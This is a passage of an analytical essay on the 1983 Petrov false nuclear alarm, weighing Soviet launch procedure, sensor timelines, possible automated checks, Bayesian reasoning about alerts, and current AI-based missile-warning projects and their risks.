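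It matters whether anything would have prevented leaders from skipping the fourth step. In a comment on a Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) post about Soviet launch posture, a reader asked Podvig what would have happened if the general secretary had demanded an immediate launch. Podvig replied that nobody could launch without a preliminary command and that the general secretary did not have sole authority. Podvig's reply answers the reader's question, but leaves open whether a group of leaders who had issued the preliminary command could then have ordered a launch before any explosion.

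Soviet leaders could apparently have launched on early warning alone. Podvig writes in 2025 that the system technically allowed this, although he thinks Soviet planners considered it extremely risky. For the leaders, waiting for explosions was therefore a matter of doctrine and procedure, which the equipment would not have enforced. That is still a considerable safeguard, but it means the 2022 statement that no missiles would have flown is a prediction about how frightened people would have behaved.

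The 2025 paper describes late Soviet procedure in general and does not establish which parts were in place in September 1983. In 2000, Forden and colleagues, including Podvig, wrote that the launch authority arrangements of the time were unclear.

### What the sensors could have shown, minute by minute

How long leaders could wait depends on the flight time of the missiles. For land-based American missiles, Forden and colleagues give 25 to 30 minutes, while Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997), in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, give 25, both less than Hoffman's 35. The timeline below assumes a 30-minute flight and that the computer raises the alarm as soon as a satellite can detect the missile. It also shows when Petrov's actions in 1983 would have fallen during that flight if the first reported launch had been real.

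| Minutes after launch | Minutes to impact | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | The missile leaves its silo; the lower atmosphere hides it from the satellite |
| About 1 | 29 | The satellite can detect the engine's heat, and the computer raises the alarm |
| About 3 | 27 | Petrov has reported a false alarm; a second launch appears on the panel |
| About 6 | 24 | Petrov has judged the whole series of launches false |
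| About 11 | 19 | The crew could have finished a full check of the system |
| 13 to 15 | 15 to 17 | Radar detects the warheads, on the more favorable estimates |
| 20 to 23 | 7 to 10 | Radar detects the warheads, on the less favorable estimates |
| 30 | 0 | The first warheads explode |

The entry at six minutes relies on a press account, quoted in Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013), in which Petrov made his decision less than five minutes after the alert began. It fits Hoffman's sequence of events.

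The radar entries are the least certain, since Hoffman allows seven to ten minutes of radar warning and Forden and colleagues up to 15. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, compared the flight paths of several possible American attacks and found that confirmation from both satellites and radars might not come until 15 to 17 minutes before impact, or even 10. His calculation used the weapons and radars of 2006 and included missiles fired from submarines. Hoffman's satellite and radar warning times add up to at most 22 minutes, which is too short for a 35-minute flight if the satellites detected the launch almost immediately. These figures may allow for the time needed to process a warning.

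A rough calculation favors the earlier times. An object at height *h* is above a radar's horizon out to a ground distance of *R* arccos(*R*/(*R* + *h*)), where *R* is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 km. An intercontinental missile typically peaks at about 1,200 km, which puts it above the horizon of a radar up to 3,600 km away. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (2003) lists six sites for the main early-warning radars, including Olenegorsk on the Kola Peninsula, in the far northwest. Halfway between Malmstrom Air Force Base and Moscow, a warhead would be about 2,800 km from Olenegorsk, and therefore above its horizon with some 15 minutes left. The radar may not have been powerful enough to detect and track a warhead at that distance, which could explain the lower estimates.

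On any of these figures, the lack of radar detections was no evidence against an attack when Petrov made his calls. Physics Today lists it among his reasons for doubting the alert, but notes that radar would not have detected missiles until minutes later. The journalist David Shipler (2022) quotes Podvig's remark that radar warning comes too late to be a useful check on the satellites, and objects that radar provided such a check in 1983. Radar may have provided that check for the higher command posts, but Petrov had already given his judgment by then.

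Later, a lack of radar detections would have become strong evidence against an attack. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50 percent. Assuming the radars would have detected 95 percent of real attacks after about 15 minutes, a lack of detections by then would have lowered that probability to about 5 percent. The remaining doubt would reflect the chance that the radars had failed or that the missiles had come through a gap in the unfinished network. By the thirtieth minute, the absence of explosions would have removed nearly all of that doubt.

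Podvig's remark about radar is consistent with his confidence that procedure would have caught the error, because the two concern different postures. For a country that means to fire before impact, radar confirmation arrives very late. Blair and colleagues allow a "few minutes" for a launch order to reach the missiles. If that means four minutes, which is a reasonable reading, leaders who waited for radar would have between 3 and 13 minutes to assess the attack and decide, while leaders who acted on the satellites alone would have about 25. The extra time is an incentive to act without radar confirmation. A country that intends to wait for explosions has no such deadline and can use radar evidence that arrives in the last ten minutes.

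Missiles launched from submarines would have shortened all these times. Blair and colleagues write that Western submarines about 3,200 km from Moscow forced Russia in the 1990s to plan to detect an attack, decide on a response and transmit the order in under 15 minutes. The 1983 alarm concerned land-based missiles, but a Soviet leader who believed it might have expected submarine missiles to arrive first.

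### Blair's case that leaders would have fired

Bruce Blair, the best-known critic of Podvig's reading of Soviet posture, was an American Minuteman missile launch officer before he became a scholar of nuclear command. Asked about Petrov, Blair said that Soviet leaders, told of an attack and given a couple of minutes to decide, would have chosen to retaliate. He described the whole Soviet system in 1983 as set up to expect an attack and retaliate very quickly.

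Blair (2014), in *Mad Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, argues that neither superpower could risk absorbing a first strike, because a few warheads could kill its leaders or cut them off from their forces, leaving nobody able to order the surviving missiles launched. American presidents had reduced this problem by giving some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. Soviet leaders refused to delegate, so retaliation depended more on a few people in Moscow. Blair holds that they responded by digging deep bunkers, building the "dead hand" apparatus and adopting launch on warning. Doubts about retaliation remained so strong, he argues, that in a crisis both sides were ready to strike first.

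Leaders might abandon a doctrine of waiting under this kind of pressure. If they believed the alarm, they would have expected to die within half an hour and would have had to trust someone else to retaliate. Blair also stressed how little deliberation the procedures encouraged. Arms Control Wonk's *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (2007) quotes him describing the process in both countries as "going to war by checklist."

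The circumstances of September 1983 make it easier to imagine Petrov's superiors believing the alarm. Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack, and Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB counterintelligence chief, later said the danger was that they would attack first because they expected the Americans to. The Air Defense Forces, which ran the early-warning army and the command center above it, had shot down a Korean airliner, flight KAL 007, on 1 September after misjudging an ambiguous target. Shooting at an aircraft inside Soviet airspace was a much smaller decision than launching a nuclear strike, and different people made it, but the case counts against assuming that higher levels of command would have caught an error.

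Podvig draws the opposite conclusion from the political background. He argues that Soviet planners expected nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war, during which they would raise the readiness of their forces and move the leaders to protected command centers. An attack without such a prelude would have seemed implausible. In his 2006 article, he describes a strong bias against launching on warning in peacetime but considers it a real option in a crisis. His conclusion therefore depends largely on whether Soviet leaders saw September 1983 as a tense peacetime or the beginning of a crisis. He also cautions in the article that a serious enough false warning could itself change how leaders saw the situation.

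The Soviet move toward launch under attack gives Blair's side some further support. Under that posture, leaders would use the minutes before impact to decide on retaliation and prepare it. A false alert would have mattered more, because they might have decided to retaliate before anyone discovered the error. But they would still have had to wait for explosions before giving the order, and in 1983 the Soviet Union was only beginning to build the forces this posture required.

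### The evidence on launch posture

Podvig did not always hold his present view. The 2001 chapter describes launch on warning as the main option in Soviet doctrine and says a large program to support it dates to the 1970s. The chapter acknowledges having almost no information about the command system and calls a 1995 book by Blair the most complete description available. Both sides of the present disagreement then relied on much the same material.

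Podvig's later account relies heavily on Gennady Khromov, an official who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s. In notes he wrote in a copy of the Russian edition, two of which the 2019 post reproduces, Khromov distinguished three kinds of strike. *Vstrechnyy udar* is launch on warning, and *otvetnyy udar* is retaliation after impact. *Otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* comes between them, and Khromov wrote that leaders could order it only after the first nuclear explosions on the territory of the country under attack. Western writers had commonly translated this last term as launch on warning, as had the 2001 book. Podvig now thinks that was wrong, and that he and his colleagues had let American categories shape their description of Soviet plans.

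If Podvig is right, some of the disagreement may come from translation. Blair's 1993 book, *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*, drew on discussions with American and Russian experts, including former Soviet launch officers. An officer who told him about *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* could easily have given him the impression that the Soviet Union planned to fire on warning, though nobody has shown that this happened. Launch officers would also have known far more about how to carry out an order than about what would lead Soviet leaders to give one.

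Soviet spending fits Khromov's account fairly well. The program for launch under attack centered on missiles, above all the R-36M2, that could survive nearby nuclear explosions and fly through the resulting clouds. Khromov said that hardening the missiles, especially their electronics, cost as much as building the hardened silos of the early 1970s. Planners who expected to fire everything before the first warhead arrived would have had less reason to pay for this hardening, though they might have wanted it in case the decision to launch came late.

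The two sides also seem to disagree less about how many missiles would survive than about how many would be enough. Blair and colleagues wrote in 1997 that the Russian General Staff evidently feared being left with only tens of missiles after a systematic American attack. Blair thinks losses on that scale explain why planners would want to fire early. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which the military expected about 15 percent of its mobile launchers to survive and calculated that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. He takes this as a sign that planners considered a small surviving force sufficient and so felt no pressure to use their missiles before losing them.

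Even the 2001 chapter, which is closer to Blair on posture, describes a large obstacle between Petrov's alarm and a launch. In its account, the satellites could trigger a preliminary command, but leaders could not issue launch codes until the early-warning system as a whole had produced a "missile attack" signal, which normally required the radars to confirm what the satellites had seen. (The satellite center's own alarm used the same words.) Radars could generate the signal without satellites, but the chapter mentions no way for satellites to generate it without radars. The general secretary and the minister of defense could have deliberately bypassed this safeguard by ordering the General Staff to create the signal by hand, as they would have had to do for a first strike.

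The Russian mission to the United Nations similarly stated in 2006 that neither country would even consider using nuclear weapons on data from a single source. Russia had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Carnegie Endowment (2015) reports that the modern Russian system also depends on radar. Leaders decide on a launch only after radars have established the scale of an attack and where the warheads are going. It is uncertain how strictly the rule applied in 1983, when the radar network was incomplete.

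Podvig's argument about September 1983 is therefore stronger than Blair's, though by a smaller margin than his firmest statements suggest. By Podvig's account, the alarm would not have led to a launch because there were no explosions, and by the older account because radar would not have confirmed it. Blair's prediction holds only if Soviet leaders would have believed that five reported launches were an attack and then set aside at least one of these safeguards. Five launches may also have been too few. Forden and colleagues report that, according to Russian experts, launch under attack required the detection of a massive American strike, although some Western analysts thought a smaller one would be enough. A Soviet launch that night was possible, but it would have required several further errors.

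### What would settle the disagreement

The most useful document would be the log of the General Staff's central command post for that night, which would show when the alarm arrived, how the duty officers assessed it, and whether anyone called the leaders. The report of the commission of inquiry might show the same and explain why this alarm received more attention than others. According to a semi-official history that Podvig cites, the incident led to a "stern conversation" between the minister of defense and the system's chief designer. This suggests anger about faulty equipment but does not indicate how close anyone came to acting.

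Those records would cover only one night, so resolving the dispute about posture would require the operating instructions in force in 1983, particularly any rule on whether leaders could order a launch between the preliminary command and the first explosion. The General Staff's three-volume *Strategy of Deep Operations*, written between 1977 and 1986, would also help. According to an interview record at the National Security Archive, it was the basic reference for Soviet nuclear and conventional planning, and General-Colonel Andrian Danilevich directed its authors. His testimony matters because he worked where the plans were made, whereas Khromov's expertise was mainly in weapons programs.

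*C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation* (2003), by Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command systems, comes closest among published sources to an insider's description of the procedure. Podvig cites it for the conference call, the preliminary command, the wait for explosions and the powers of the reserve command post. However, Yarynich used different terms, and Podvig's "preliminary command" combines two orders that Yarynich kept separate, so Podvig's sequence is best checked first against the pages he cites. The Center for Defense Information, where Blair also worked, published the book, which contains some of the best evidence against Blair's position.

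Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* draws heavily on the papers of Vitaly Kataev, a Communist Party official who dealt with the defense industry. Podvig, who helped Hoffman prepare some of this material, recalls nothing in it that contradicts Khromov. His recollection is weaker support than a document confirming the rule would be. The papers are valuable on weapons programs and planners' discussions, but they are unlikely to record what a duty officer did with an alarm at half past midnight.

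### The human judgment that remained

Podvig's critique considerably weakens the story that one man saved the world, but it weakens the argument against automation less. If the Soviet military had replaced only Petrov with a program that confirmed the alarm, the program's report would have gone to officers in three more command posts and then to a conference call of political and military leaders. They would probably have had the time and the procedures to discover the mistake. But they would have discovered it as Petrov did, by comparing the computer's output with what they knew about the system and the adversary, and with the absence of detections by other sensors. The critique shows that the Soviet system contained more human judgment than the popular story suggests, but not how a system without that judgment would have performed.

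Podvig writes that the satellites' designers took particular pride in having computers rather than people assess the signals, and on this occasion the algorithm was wrong. He also concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had stayed silent or had confirmed the attack. If he had said nothing, his superiors would have had an alarm without his opinion of it, whereas if he had confirmed the attack, they would have had to overrule both the computer and the officer who knew it best to stop the alarm.

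Some of the protection did not depend on anyone's judgment. A program can follow a rule to wait for radar confirmation or for explosions as reliably as an officer can, perhaps more so, since an officer might break the rule out of fear. For the launch decision itself, the delay built into Soviet procedure may have mattered more than whether a person or a computer made the first assessment.

That protection was specific to the Soviet Union in 1983. American planners wrote launch on warning and launch under attack into the US war plan during the Carter and Reagan years, according to records published by the National Security Archive (2019). Podvig's 2006 article suggests that the American warning system's good reputation is itself a danger, because the system might produce fewer false alarms than the Russian one, but operators would be more inclined to believe them. Since 2020, Russian doctrine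 has listed reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions that could permit nuclear use. Podvig doubts that this makes launch on warning Russia's preferred option, since the geography is the same as it was in 1983, but he thinks that a real move toward launch on warning would make any false alarm more dangerous.

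## The argument that better automation could have caught the error

Soviet procedure would probably have stopped the false alert after the computer raised it, but another criticism of the Petrov argument is that the computer should never have raised it. On this view, the episode shows that one poorly designed program failed, and a better one would have rejected the signal before it reached Petrov. The lesson would then be to improve automated warning, since removing the machines would not fix the fault.

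The Soviet inquiry reportedly blamed the software, which gives this view some support. Automated sensors have also stopped false alerts. A Cato Institute analysis counts at least four false alerts of nuclear war in about 20 years. In three of them, satellites showed leaders that no attack was under way while other systems indicated one. The satellites caused the alarm only in 1983.

Oko already had many automatic checks, and by Petrov's count the signal passed 28 or 29 of them. To show that better automation could have caught the error, critics would have to identify a check that the system lacked, that Soviet engineers could have run with the data available in 1983, and that they could have thought of without hindsight.

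### Five checks a program could have run

| Check | Method | Did the data exist in 1983? | Available when Petrov first called? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sun lined up with the satellite and the missile field? | Simple rule | Yes | Yes |
| Does the signal match a missile's heat? | Simple rule or machine learning | For launches, probably; for rare reflections, no | Yes |
| Does a second satellite detect it? | Simple rule | Probably not at that hour | No |
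| Do the radars detect it? | Simple rule | Yes, with gaps in coverage | No |
| Is the reported attack too small to be plausible? | Simple rule | Yes | Yes |

The sun check needs only the positions of the satellite, the missile field and the sun. Soviet controllers knew the first two and could have taken the third from astronomical tables. A program could calculate how close the sun lay to the satellite's line of sight and mark any detection as suspect when the angle was too small. It would not need cloud data. Forden and colleagues based their reconstruction on this kind of calculation.

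The engineers may not have known that this alignment mattered. According to PBS, it may have been the first time the alignment had occurred since the system became operational. The engineers also had little experience with the system. According to Podvig's 2002 history, Oko satellites began watching the operational missile fields only in early 1981, so September 1983 was their third autumn. The designers knew that sunlight could be a problem, but apparently they worried more that it would hide a launch than that it would look like one. Podvig says they spread the satellites over nine orbital slots largely so that several could watch the same area, which made it unlikely that direct sunlight or reflections from clouds would blind them all at once.

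A sun rule that discarded every detection during these alignments would also have created a vulnerability, because American planners could have calculated the same alignments and known when the program would ignore a launch. A safer rule would have lowered the alarm's reliability rating and required other evidence.

The M-10 already checked whether the signal matched a missile's heat, and that check failed to catch the error. The Soviet Union probably had recordings of real American launches to compare against, because Podvig concludes that the prototype satellites of the late 1970s were most likely watching test launches from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. But it would have had few or no recordings of clouds reflecting sunlight like mirrors. Machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples, might have combined brightness, motion and duration better than fixed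 rules did. Without examples of this kind of reflection, though, it could have made the same mistake.

Anomaly detection software flags data unlike what a working sensor or a real attack would produce. It might have done better because it does not need examples of every fault. Cosmos 1382 was reporting unusually many objects that night, and even a simple limit on their number could have flagged the satellite before the alarm sounded. The flag would not have shown that the alarm was false, since a real attack would also look unusual. A useful program would have had to compare the data with both an ordinary night and a simulated attack. The data from 26 September showed too many objects for an ordinary night and too few launches for the attack that Soviet officers expected.

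A second satellite would have been the best early check, but probably none was in position. Podvig's list puts the seven working satellites in six of the nine slots. Satellites in neighboring slots reached their high points about two hours and 40 minutes apart, and each watched the missile fields for about six hours. The slots on both sides of Cosmos 1382's were empty, and the nearest occupied ones were more than five hours away. If each satellite's watch was centered on its high point, only Cosmos 1382 had the fields in view when the alarm sounded. This calculation is rough, but it fits Podvig's statement that the system had double coverage for most of the day, not all of it. A program that required detections from two satellites would have had to ignore every launch at that hour or make an exception to the rule.

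Radar could not have confirmed or ruled out an attack until several minutes after Petrov's calls. The Soviet plan of 1972 had included a faster alternative, over-the-horizon radar, which bounces its signal off the upper atmosphere and can detect a missile almost immediately after launch. It would have allowed an early check on the warning, but Podvig reports that these radars failed to meet expectations and played no significant role in the system.

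The check on the size of the attack would have been the easiest to program, and it comes closest to Petrov's own reasoning. It would also have suited Oko, whose main task, according to Podvig, was to detect an attack large enough to threaten Soviet retaliation. The system did not have to detect isolated launches. Yet the computer issued a more serious message when it registered several launches. A program could instead have reported that five launches were more likely to be a fault than an attack.

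A rule that dismissed small attacks would not have caught other false alarms. The American false alarm of November 1979 looked like a massive strike, and in June 1980 American displays showed as many as 2,020 incoming missiles. A small number of missiles can also look like the start of a larger attack. The Arms Control Association says a single research rocket launched off Norway in January 1995 looked on Russian radars like the initial phase of an American attack. A program that dismissed small attacks would need a second rule for how long to wait for more missiles.

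The two checks most likely to have helped in time, on the sun and on the size of the attack, needed no artificial intelligence, which supports the claim that the 1983 fault was poor automation. But both are easy to choose today because we know, or at least strongly suspect, what caused the alarm. Engineers in 1982 would have had to choose them without knowing which of many possible faults would occur.

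### What engineers changed in Oko

The Soviet response relied heavily on additional satellites. Cosmos 1546, the first operational geostationary satellite, launched in March 1984 and reached its position over the Atlantic in May. It watched the American missile fields at the same shallow angle as the others, but around the clock. That year the Soviet Union also launched seven satellites into the original type of orbit, some of them as replacements. One filled an empty slot next to that of Cosmos 1382. The constellation reached its full size of nine satellites in 1987.

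The timing of the geostationary satellite's launch is weaker evidence for the cloud explanation than it looks. Podvig reports that the Soviet Union registered the orbital position with the International Telecommunication Union in 1981 and planned to begin using it in 1982. The plan therefore predated the false alert, although the alert may have hurried the launch.

Forden and colleagues do not say how the later filters for reflections worked, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better software and how much from a second view.

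### A worked example

Probability theory offers a way to combine these checks. The odds of an attack are the probability that it is happening divided by the probability that it is not. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence in an attack ÷ probability of the evidence without one)

The numbers below are invented for illustration, and the calculation treats the pieces of evidence as independent. As in the earlier example, the chance of an attack on a given night is one in 100,000 and the satellites raise a false alert on one night in 1,000, but here they detect only 95 percent of attacks. An alert therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.95 ÷ 0.001, or 950. The calculation also assumes that a report of only five missiles is 50 times more likely in a false alert than in a real attack, and that the radars would show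 no missiles in 5 percent of real attacks and on 99 percent of occasions when there is no attack. The last column repeats the calculation for a crisis in which the chance of an attack that night is one in 100.

| Evidence so far | Effect on the odds | Chance of attack, quiet night | Chance of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alert | None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Satellite alert | Multiplied by 950 | About 0.9% | About 91% |
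| Only five missiles | Divided by 50 | About 0.02% | About 16% |
| Radar silence | Divided by about 20 | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1% |

The same alert is almost certainly false on a quiet night and probably real in a crisis. The sensors perform identically in both columns, but the prior, the chance of an attack before the alert, is 1,000 times higher in the crisis column. With these numbers the three pieces of evidence almost cancel out, so the final probability of an attack in each column is close to the prior.

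No satellite or radar can measure the prior, and a programmer who does not state one still builds one in by choosing a threshold. With a threshold of 90 percent, a program using the crisis prior and only the satellite alert would just confirm the attack.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a post on Podvig's website, reaches a similar conclusion from history. If planners assume that the enemy can attack at any minute, that assumption shapes their procedures and comes to dominate both the checklists and the judgment of the people using them. Podvig suggests that this assumption may matter more than whether the technology is old-fashioned or includes sophisticated AI.

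The example can also be used to interpret Petrov's remark that the odds were 50-50. In the example, a 50 percent estimate after an alert of five missiles, and before any word from radar, corresponds to a prior of about 5 percent. Petrov would then have considered an attack that night a serious possibility even before the siren. It is equally possible that he did not reason this way, or that he gave the five missiles less weight than the example does.

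A program that assumes two satellites' errors are independent can badly overestimate the chance of an attack. Suppose that a second satellite confirms the alert on the quiet night, before anyone considers the number of missiles. If its errors are independent of the first's, the confirmation multiplies the odds by another 950 and raises the chance of an attack from 0.9 percent to 90 percent. But if the same reflection would cause a false alert from the second satellite half the time, the confirmation only roughly doubles the odds, and the chance of an attack is still below 2 percent.

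Shared causes can also weaken reassuring evidence. If an attacker could disable or evade the radars so that they missed half of real attacks, their failure to detect an attack would lower the crisis figure from 16 percent to about 9 percent, rather than to 1 percent.

### Current projects

The United States has already tried machine learning on part of this problem. *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), a US Space Force announcement, describes a program to reduce false missile tracks. At the time, Space Force personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. A trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks showed that the program could remove 80 percent of the false ones without discarding a real event.

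Northrop Grumman developed the software for the Space-Based Infrared System, the American missile-warning satellites. C4ISRNET, a defense news site, reported in January 2024 that the company was training it on real data to recognize features such as speed, shape and altitude. A company director said the program would alert the operator when something did not seem like a real missile, and the operator would decide. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* gave 2025 as the planned start of operations.

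An 80 percent cut would leave about 240 false tracks for every real one. The program reportedly discarded no real events, but if the trial had the same mix of tracks as normal operations, it included only about 80 of them. Zero misses in 80 cases is compatible with a true miss rate of up to almost 4 percent. A trial with a larger share of real events would support a stronger claim.

These tracks differ from warnings of nuclear war, since a "real event" is presumably any real missile, including a test or an attack in a regional war. The project is therefore quite relevant to 1983, when the computer's first mistake was to report a missile where there was none. It is less useful when a missile is real and the uncertainty is about where it is going or why someone launched it.

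The Pentagon's newer plans are broader. In September 2026 its office for commercial technology, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), was seeking proposals for AI software that would combine satellite images, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports. DIU's call for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, specifies results within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably within two. Each result must include a confidence score, an explanation of the reasoning and a record of its data sources. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, presents the project as an aid to missile defense, where operators have little time and few interceptors.

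The record of sources is particularly useful for avoiding the independence error, because five reports that all derive from one satellite should count as one piece of evidence. The intelligence reports could also help the software estimate the prior, although an agency's fears might bias the result, as they did in the Soviet VRYAN program. DIU wants outputs for human analysts and for "automated workflows", so the same score could inform an officer or trigger another machine.

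*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), a commentary for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, makes a broader case for using AI to verify alerts. It cites a proposal from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, for software that would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. It also cites work by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) on using AI to find unusual sensor readings that indicate a fault. The UNIDIR idea would probably have been more useful in 1983, because the M-10 was already comparing signatures.

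Agahi does not suggest that software could do the whole job, because it may lack the political and military context. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* similarly treats AI decision support as relatively low-risk and likely to be stabilizing, but recommends against using AI to launch retaliation automatically.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, lists anomaly detection among the lower-risk uses that the US government should try first. It also recommends firm barriers against extending such tools to more sensitive decisions without new tests and approval. Participants thought that using AI to combine data from early-warning sites could increase the risk of an accidental error, which is a reason for caution about projects like DIU's.

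### Training data and unfamiliar conditions

The lack of recorded nuclear attacks to train on limits a program's overall judgment, but it matters much less for the narrower task of recognizing a missile. Countries test missiles regularly and have fired many in recent wars, and the American trial used real launches. A large nuclear attack might still look different from single launches, with many missiles close together and sensors under attack, so engineers would have to simulate it. The program's performance would depend on how realistic the simulations were.

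Conditions that nobody anticipated are harder to handle. Lin (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that machine learning is fundamentally statistics. It can find patterns in existing data, but it handles "unknown unknowns" no better than people do, and people can sometimes guess at things outside the data. Lin adds that people generally cannot follow how an advanced system reaches its conclusions, which makes a surprising answer hard to check.

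The 1983 alert fits this objection, since that alignment may have been new to the system. A program trained on Oko's earlier data might have had no category for the reflection and classified it as the closest match, a missile. Anomaly detection partly answers the objection because it can flag unfamiliar data without identifying them. Someone would still have to decide how to respond to the signal, with perhaps 25 minutes left.

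Lin's best example is the American training tape of 1979. A realistic tape would supply all the sensor data expected in an attack, so an AI that combined those data would almost certainly have judged the attack to be real. Recognizing the mistake required other evidence. This argument is convincing for a program that received its data after the tape had entered the system, but less so for one with its own connection to the sensors, because a simple rule could have compared the warning with the raw satellite data, as officials did. Whether automation would have helped in 1979 therefore depends more on where it got its data than on how intelligent it was.

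### Deception and the cost of missing an attack

An adversary could exploit a program's rules. It might attack when the sun rule was in force, use so few missiles that the attack looked implausible, or launch decoys. Decoys are already a concern for missile defense. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors* reports that DIU asked companies in February 2026 for sensors that could tell decoys from real missiles. An adversary might also insert false data to create an alarm. After the American false alarms of June 1980, a Senate report expressed concern that an enemy could use stray data to confuse the whole warning system.

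Corroboration makes deception harder, because an attacker would have to fool an infrared sensor and a radar in ways that agree. Keeping some rules secret would help too, although an attacker would still know the sun's position. Human officers can also be deceived, and an enemy who knew that they dismissed small attacks could exploit this just as easily. But officers may disagree with one another, whereas every copy of a program will make the same mistake.

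Even without an enemy trying to exploit them, checks that remove false alerts will sometimes remove real ones. If a program confirms an attack only when it passes five independent checks, and a real attack passes each of them 95 percent of the time, the program will miss about 23 percent of real attacks. Engineers can reduce these misses, but not eliminate them, by letting each check change the probability of an attack, as in the worked example, instead of letting one failed check rule out an attack. In that example, a real attack with five missiles that evaded the radars would still get a probability of only 1 percent, even in a crisis.

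A country that relies on launch on warning has the most to lose from a missed attack, so its leaders will want fewer checks on alerts. Strict filters are easiest to accept in countries that don't rely on it, where a false alert is least likely to cause a launch.

### Whether anyone could trust such a system

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who works on the safety of complex systems, argues in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019) that nuclear command systems have been safe mostly because engineers designed them conservatively. She would prohibit AI in them because nobody can provide adequate assurance that it will behave safely, and would minimize other software where simpler hardware can do the job.

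Part of the argument is that accidents often occur even when every component works as specified. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its legs produced a normal, expected signal as they unfolded. The software's engineers had been told that such a signal would mean a landing, so the software treated it as one and shut down the engines too early. The 1983 alert was somewhat similar. The satellite detected real infrared light, the crew found no malfunction, and the error came from the way sunlight, orbit and software interacted. Testing the satellite and the computer separately might not have revealed it.

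The June 1980 false alarm also suggests that more checks don't always make a system safer. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) continuously sent messages to other command centers to confirm that the circuits were working, and these messages included a field for the number of incoming missiles. A faulty 47-cent chip began putting the digit 2 into that field, so a feature intended to check the system produced a false warning of an attack. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* reports that NORAD later changed the message format.

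But a simple automatic check could have caught the error in the same incident. On 6 June, the displays at three command centers showed 2,000, 6 and 2,020 missiles, while no sensor detected an attack. A program that compared the displays with one another and with the sensors could have found the contradiction within seconds. It would have needed no machine learning, and engineers could have tested it thoroughly.

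Leveson's objection therefore counts heavily against putting a learned model in charge of assessment and much less against the sun rule or a comparison of displays. Leveson also proposes an alternative method of hazard analysis that starts from a dangerous action and works backward to the circumstances that could produce it. In 2005 the US Missile Defense Agency used the method on its ballistic missile defense system. A fictionalized account of the results includes a short interval in which a test command could reach live interceptors without any component failing. Engineers applying the method to Oko would have had to ask what besides a missile could make the computer report a launch, and they would probably have listed reflected sunlight.

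Methods for testing AI have developed since the 2019 judgment that it cannot be assured, but in 2026 the Federation of American Scientists still described the science of evaluating the most advanced AI systems as nascent. The Federation noted that these systems can be very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so good average performance is not enough for a task where one rare error could be catastrophic.

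### A test on recorded data

Engineers could test whether better automation would have caught the 1983 error if the raw data from that night survive among Oko's recordings of natural backgrounds. They could build a program using only recordings made before September 1983, fix its rules, and then run it on the false alert mixed with ordinary nights and real test launches. People who did not know the cause of the alarm should choose the rules, because anyone who knew it would add a check for sunlight.

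The program would have to reject the false alert without missing many real launches. Showing with 95 percent confidence that it raised fewer than one false alert per 1,000 nights would take about 3,000 nights without one, or more than eight years of data. Showing with the same confidence that it detected at least 95 percent of launches would require it to detect 59 out of 59. These figures assume that the nights and launches are independent and representative, but a night with a rare alignment of the sun is not representative.

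A second stage should use false alerts with other causes, such as the training tape and the faulty chip, and withhold some of them from the designers. It should also include cases of deliberate deception. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing people and AI together under realistic conditions, so officers should judge the same cases with and without the program.

Researchers could give language models a version of this test. The models would receive the information Petrov had, in the order he received it, and estimate the probability that the attack was real. The researchers would vary the number of missiles, the political background and whether the attack was real, and would change enough details that a model could not recognize the Petrov episode. Unlike the crisis games that Payne and Tao ran, this test would measure whether a model can recognize a false alert, separately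 from whether it would choose to use nuclear weapons.

If a program built only on the earlier data rejected the 1983 alert and still detected real launches, that would be good evidence that poor automation was to blame. If only programs designed with knowledge of the reflection succeeded, the error could still have been fixed, but probably only after it had happened once.

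## The argument that a human in the loop is not enough

People often cite the Petrov episode as a reason to keep a human in the loop, so that a system cannot act until a person approves. Some critics agree that Petrov judged well and that his computer failed, but think this lesson overstates the protection a person provides. They argue that a person protects against a machine's errors only if they are willing and able to reject its output, and that working with automation makes people less willing and able to do this.

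In *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, Kania (2018) credits Petrov with helping to prevent a nuclear war, but argues from his case that having a human "notionally" in the loop is not enough, because people tend to defer to automated recommendations. She expects this tendency to grow as people get used to relying on algorithms in daily life. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* likewise attributes the main risk of military AI to how people use and over-rely on it, rather than to the technology itself.

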